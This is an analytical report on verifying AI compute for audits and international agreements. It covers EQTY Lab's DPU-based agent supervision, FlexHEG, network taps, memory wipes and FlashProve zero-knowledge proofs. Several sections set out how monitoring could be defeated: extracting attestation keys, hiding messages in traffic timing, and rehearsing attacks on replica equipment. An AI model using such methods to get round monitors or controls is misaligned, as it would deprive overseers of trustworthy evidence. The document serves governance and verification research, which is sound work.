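Verifiable Runtime, EQTY Lab's 2026 product for supervising AI agents, runs on NVIDIA's BlueField data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor in the server. The DPU reads the agent's working memory directly, checks the agent's behaviour against a policy and signs a record with its own keys. EQTY Lab says that the agent cannot reach the DPU or change the policy, and that the overhead is "near-zero", but its announcement includes no measurements.

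The table compares these products with offline licensing and FlexHEG. The announcements do not specify who can switch the products off, so those entries are inferences from how the company describes them.

| | Who writes the rule | Who can remove it | What happens on a breach | Which chips it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A regulator | The chip maker, by signing new firmware | The chip halts once its allowance runs out | Every chip with the licensing firmware |
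| FlexHEG | The owner, a government or a group of states | Whoever has the right to update the rules | The processor blocks the operation; tampering wipes the keys | Chips built or fitted with the enclosure |
| Governance gate | The customer, sometimes to comply with a law | The customer | The gate halts the AI system | Intel and NVIDIA chips on which the customer installs it |
| Verifiable Runtime | The customer | The customer, but not the agent | The DPU enforces the policy on the agent | Servers with BlueField DPUs on which the customer installs it |

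The gate and the licence both stop a computation, but they protect different people. A hospital might install the gate to stop employees from running models that have not passed its privacy checks, and it can later change that policy. A licensing scheme has to keep working even when the owner of the chips wants to remove it.

Attestation could narrow this difference. If an auditor required fresh evidence every day that the gate was running with an agreed policy, a customer who removed the gate could no longer produce that evidence. The customer could still break the rule, but could not hide the gate's removal from that machine. The commitment would be binding only if the hardware also prevented removal until an agreed date, a feature EQTY Lab does not advertise.

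### Whether the market will build the parts

The best argument for the commercial route is that both kinds of product need the same expensive components. Offline licensing depends on secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature, and on a unique identity for each chip. EQTY Lab's records depend on attestation and protected keys. CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the features its proposals required. Companies had funded these features for ordinary reasons, such as keeping unauthorised applications off iPhones.

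A regulator could use encrypted links between chips to limit the size of a cluster, by controlling which chips receive the keys. The same hardware supports confidential computing. O'Gara and colleagues noted that the H100 could encrypt its traffic with the main processor, but that confidential computing across several GPUs would probably also require encrypting the direct links between them. NVIDIA built its 72-GPU confidential rack for customers who want to protect their models and data.

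Verifiable Runtime also supports the argument. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an early FlexHEG could use a custom network controller as the guarantee processor for a whole server. BlueField is already a separate processor that monitors a server, and EQTY Lab is building enforcement software for it. Their report also cites EQTY Lab's white paper as an example of private work on verification that governments could build on. Customers would find faults in such products long before a treaty depended on them.

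However, CNAS also warned that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A data centre's owner has that access. TEEs are at least designed to keep out the operator's software, whereas the stated threat for Verifiable Runtime is an AI agent, which cannot open the server and attach probes to the circuit board.

More sales would not necessarily solve this. Customers will pay for encryption because it protects their own secrets, but few would pay extra for a chip that destroys itself when someone opens the case, or that stops when a regulator withholds a licence. The market is therefore likely to supply attestation and encrypted links, but not features that restrict an unwilling owner. Governments would probably have to create the demand for those features. CNAS (2024) later recommended doing this through export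 policy, by exempting chips with certain security features from new restrictions.

### Domestic audits

Audits of American AI companies are an easier test, because the auditor and the company answer to the same courts. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

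As reported, neither the accord nor the Illinois law requires attested evidence. An auditor could presumably rely on documents and interviews, as auditors in other fields do. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could add such a requirement.

The objection about hardening carries less weight here. A company that tampered with its chips would need its engineers to stay silent, and it would risk prosecution if it used the results to deceive an auditor. CNAS says it may be enough for chips to show signs of tampering if inspectors can visit occasionally, and a domestic auditor could arrange such visits. EQTY Lab's existing records could then help answer specific questions, such as whether a company ran a promised safety test on the same model it later released. They would be less useful for the largest training runs, which probably still don't fit inside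 TEEs, or for finding unrecorded runs.

The commercial argument is weaker than it looks here because it depends on customers wanting the evidence, and a company that can pass its audit with documents has little reason to pay for attested records as well. Petrie and colleagues recommend adding attestation and tamper protection to security standards for data centres, such as FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. The accord's standards could similarly allow attested records as evidence that a control was in place. Companies would then have a reason to buy the technology, and auditors would gain experience with it before the Illinois requirement begins.

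## Verification between states that do not trust each other

Unlike a company and its domestic auditor, the United States and China share no courts, and each has intelligence agencies that could spend years working out how to defeat a system meant to check it. Attested records are much weaker evidence in this setting, for reasons that better software would not remove:

1. An attested record is only as trustworthy as the keys in the chip that signed it.
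2. The state under inspection has physical possession of the chip.
3. The company that designed the chip is subject to the laws of one of the rivals.
4. Neither rival can therefore rest an agreement on the record alone.

### Why possession and nationality matter

A government that extracted the attestation key from one genuine processor could sign statements about computations that never happened, and those statements would pass every check that an accurate record passes.

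Shavit warned that unlimited physical access is enough to defeat attestation, so possession makes extraction more likely. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that confidential computing typically gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have already broken commercial TEEs with physical attacks. A bank that rents servers can reasonably assume that its cloud provider won't physically attack them, but under a treaty the data centre's owner is the party suspected of cheating.

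The chip designer's nationality creates a separate problem. Intel and NVIDIA are American, so a Chinese inspector checking attested records from an American data centre would have to trust a rival state that holds the chips and can pressure their makers. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre using NVIDIA chips would be better off, since they could trust the manufacturer and would mainly worry about extracted keys, but China might fear that the chips were leaking its secrets. With Chinese-made chips, the positions would be reversed.

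In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. Cankaya also doubts that examining the chips would show whether they can be trusted. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change that is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

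The argument seems sound, but it shows only that attested records need support from something else, not that they are worthless to a rival.

### Seals, timestamps and other layers

One way to support them is to protect the chips physically. Servers could sit in enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering, and inspectors could check a random sample, as in Shavit's design. This would make it riskier to extract a key. Cankaya regards tamper-evident seals as useful but doubts that they will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, and so adds cameras, sensors and possibly guards. None of these measures would protect against a dishonest manufacturer. If a chip maker secretly certified a second key for its own government, the chips in the data centre would show no sign of it.

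EQTY Lab anchors its manifests on the Hedera ledger, whose timestamps provide a different defence. If researchers discover a flaw in a chip in 2028, a manifest timestamped in 2026 must predate the discovery, so an auditor can rule out forgery by someone who learned of the flaw from the news. A state, however, may have found the flaw in 2025 and kept it secret. Cankaya points out that attackers can secretly test their methods on replicas of the verification equipment and use only those that have proved reliable. The timestamp would still stop the state from backdating a new record after 2028, but it cannot show that the original record was accurate.

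Verification does not have to depend on the chip alone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification for rules on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance without the others.

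| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed view of what each chip did | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A separate record of the data that chips exchange, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, to check that the declared work adds up to the expected total | Probably needs separate trusted computers to rerun the work |
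| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between different people's accounts | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Evidence a state can gather without the other's consent, including about hidden sites | Hard for third parties to verify |

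EQTY Lab's records belong in the first layer, while FlexHEG's external processor belongs with the network taps. How much combining the layers helps depends on how independent they are. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, a cheater would escape all of them less than 2% of the time. In practice, some failures would be related. A government that can intimidate its engineers weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and poor physical security would undermine both the taps and the sensors.

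Baker and colleagues also distinguish between checking the computing that a state declares and finding computing that it doesn't. To find undeclared work, inspectors have to account for the use of every known data centre and look for secret ones. Attested records help mainly with declared work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around all three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner.

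### A design without a mutually trusted chip

Cankaya's proposal assumes that neither state will ever trust the other's processors, so each side uses its own and the two compare results. The only parts that both must trust are simple enough to inspect. An optical splitter, for instance, copies a signal through fused glass fibres and has no software in which to hide anything. The system would not need new AI chips, and Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

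The prover's AI servers stand in a guarded area, and all traffic in and out has to pass through network taps, small devices that copy the data on a cable. One request to a chatbot would go through the system as follows:

1. The user's prompt enters over a monitored link, and the model's answer leaves over the same link. The tap hashes the traffic in slices, without knowing which bytes belong to the prompt.
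2. The tap sends out only the hashes. The prover's equipment retransmits them with different timing, so that the tap cannot hide a message in the pauses. Both sides store the hashes, and the prover recalculates them to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the original traffic, or a means of reproducing it exactly, and writes a manifest stating what each group of hashes represents.
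4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends them as a challenge to an isolated auditing room inside the prover's facility.
5. The prover supplies the matching traffic and the settings used. Each side's computer checks that the traffic gives the same hashes, then runs the model again to see whether it gives the same answer.
6. The computers check whether the work was inference or training, whether the model was on an approved list and whether the use was allowed. If they agree, they release a minimal result, which may be no more than the hashes that passed.

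The hashes commit the prover to its traffic before it knows which requests the verifier will choose, so it can't prepare honest data only for those. If it can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the settings or the work, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya thinks the two states would have to agree in advance on how to investigate, because a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and a verifier that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

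The tap's main advantage over EQTY Lab's toolkit is that it records traffic whether or not the owner marks it. The prover still writes the manifest, but the auditing computers test its claims against the recorded traffic. The manifest could perhaps be in EQTY Lab's format, and it would matter much less whether the signing key was sound.

Cankaya leaves open how much of an AI server's traffic a rerun could account for, since much of it consists of file transfers, remote logins and other routine data. Small hardware differences complicate these reruns as they do Shavit's, although according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes them for inference. The taps cover only the sites where inspectors install them, so they would miss a secret data centre, as would Shavit's register.

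Confidentiality may be the hardest point to negotiate, because the verifier's computer in the auditing room has access to real prompts and model code. Strict limits on outgoing data protect model weights much better than they protect ideas. If shielding limited the computer's secret transmissions to 1,000 bits a second, stealing a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would take four minutes.

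### How ready the parts are

Cankaya calls the design a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. Some parts exist as prototypes. Amodo Design, an engineering company that builds verification hardware, has tested a related method called a memory wipe, which is meant to erase any training progress a rack of servers has secretly stored. The verifier fills the rack's memory with data that the prover can't compress or regenerate quickly, then requires the prover to report the contents of random locations within a time limit. A prover that had kept part of the memory for something else could not answer in time.

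In Amodo's first test, a full wipe took about 24 hours per rack and could leave more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched, because solid-state drives contain spare capacity that the host computer cannot normally reach. Keeping the drives outside the rack might cut the time to about 43 minutes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes wipes every few minutes, so that the owner would not have time to upload new versions of a model before losing them. Amodo's wipe was far too slow for that, though this was an initial test.

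Governments could still act before these tools are ready. David (in Somerville) argues that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would then allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work. The tools therefore matter mainly because they reduce what states must give up under an agreement.

### Inference first, or training too

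Researchers disagree about which permitted work to verify first. Plan A, a proposal in *AI 2040* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts with "inference-only" verification, under which monitored chips could run approved models but not train new ones. Verified training would come later.

Inference is easier to check than training because a single answer depends on fixed weights and a small input, so inspectors can rerun it with little computation. A training run changes the weights continually and may last for months. To tell the two apart, Daniel Reuter and colleagues have proposed requiring every piece of work to be reproducible from a small input and a limited amount of computation. A million tokens (pieces of words) of input take up about two megabytes, while a training run on a trillion tokens would need about a million times as much.

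Plan A would also remove the fast network between racks, which training needs much more than inference does. Suppose each rack could then exchange only 10 megabytes a second with the outside. A training update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send, and ordinary training sends one at every step. But developers can compress updates and send them less often. The model Covenant-72B was trained with updates compressed 146-fold and exchanged every 30 steps. If that worked for the trillion-parameter model and each step took 10 seconds, racks would spend about 46 minutes communicating for every 5 minutes of computation. This would be a serious slowdown, roughly tenfold, but training would still be possible. Plan A therefore combines the limit with memory wipes, reruns and other checks.

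Inference can also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and developers use the scored attempts to improve the model. A state could generate the attempts in a monitored data centre and do the training on a smaller secret cluster. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that reruns could prevent this by cutting the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. The post estimates that developers would need at least a year to work around such measures, if they could at all, but this estimate is fragile because it assumes that AI would not greatly speed up their research.

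*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 1 December 2026) argues against putting all or most technical and political bets on that approach. Lui still sees some use in it and does not propose going straight to training verification. Inference-only checks could support a coordinated pause on training. Training verification is arguably harder to build, but it would let some runs continue under agreed limits.

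If two governments were willing to cap training but not to stop it, tools that verify only inference could not check the cap, which would be the central rule of their agreement. Starting with inference still makes sense as engineering, particularly because *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. It makes less sense to postpone research on verifying training until states have decided what they want to sign.

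### FlashProve and the price of not trusting the chip

The commercial interest has already produced FlashProve, a system that needs no trusted chip. It is Anthropic's November 2026 prototype for proving which model wrote a reply. Its proofs are zkSNARKs, short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without further help from the prover. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that committing to a model's weights takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. The provider can then prove individual replies in batches after the model has produced them.

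Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. A single H100 proved about 110 tokens a second, and an ordinary processor could check a proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds for the same number in large batches.

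FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, compared with Morrison's 10% for attestation, but the verifier no longer has to trust the chip's designer or the owner's promise not to open the server, and a stolen attestation key would not help anyone forge a proof. The verifier still relies on the mathematics and on the checking program, but it can run that program on its own computer. Reducing the need for trust matters much more between rivals than it would to a hospital or a bank.

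Random sampling could also greatly reduce the overhead of proving. If a provider had to prove one reply in 1,000, the overhead would be 7% to 9.5% of ordinary inference, about the same as Morrison's figure for attestation. At one in 10,000 it would be under 1%, and a provider that secretly substituted another model for 30,000 replies would still have a 95% chance of being caught. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the verifier had picked, and the hashes from Cankaya's taps could serve as that commitment. Cankaya suggests replacing the auditing room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

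For now, FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far too few for an AI agent that works for hours. Pogorelec reports that the developers wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security but do not promise that the paper, those proofs and the running code all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". According to Razzaq, one of the uses Anthropic has in mind is checking compliance with AI pacing rules, where regulators would confirm that hardware is serving inference. Proofs of individual replies would not fully establish this, so regulators would also need to account for all the chips' time, for example with taps or power measurements.

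### What the United States and China have said

The US and Chinese governments have not yet begun choosing among these methods. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. An earlier summit in September had led to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue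 amid AI tensions* (2026).

None of these accounts names a method of verification. The one specific rule Bessent described would also be hard to check with chips, taps or proofs. These tools might show which model recommended a strike, but not whether an officer had seriously considered the recommendation before approving it.
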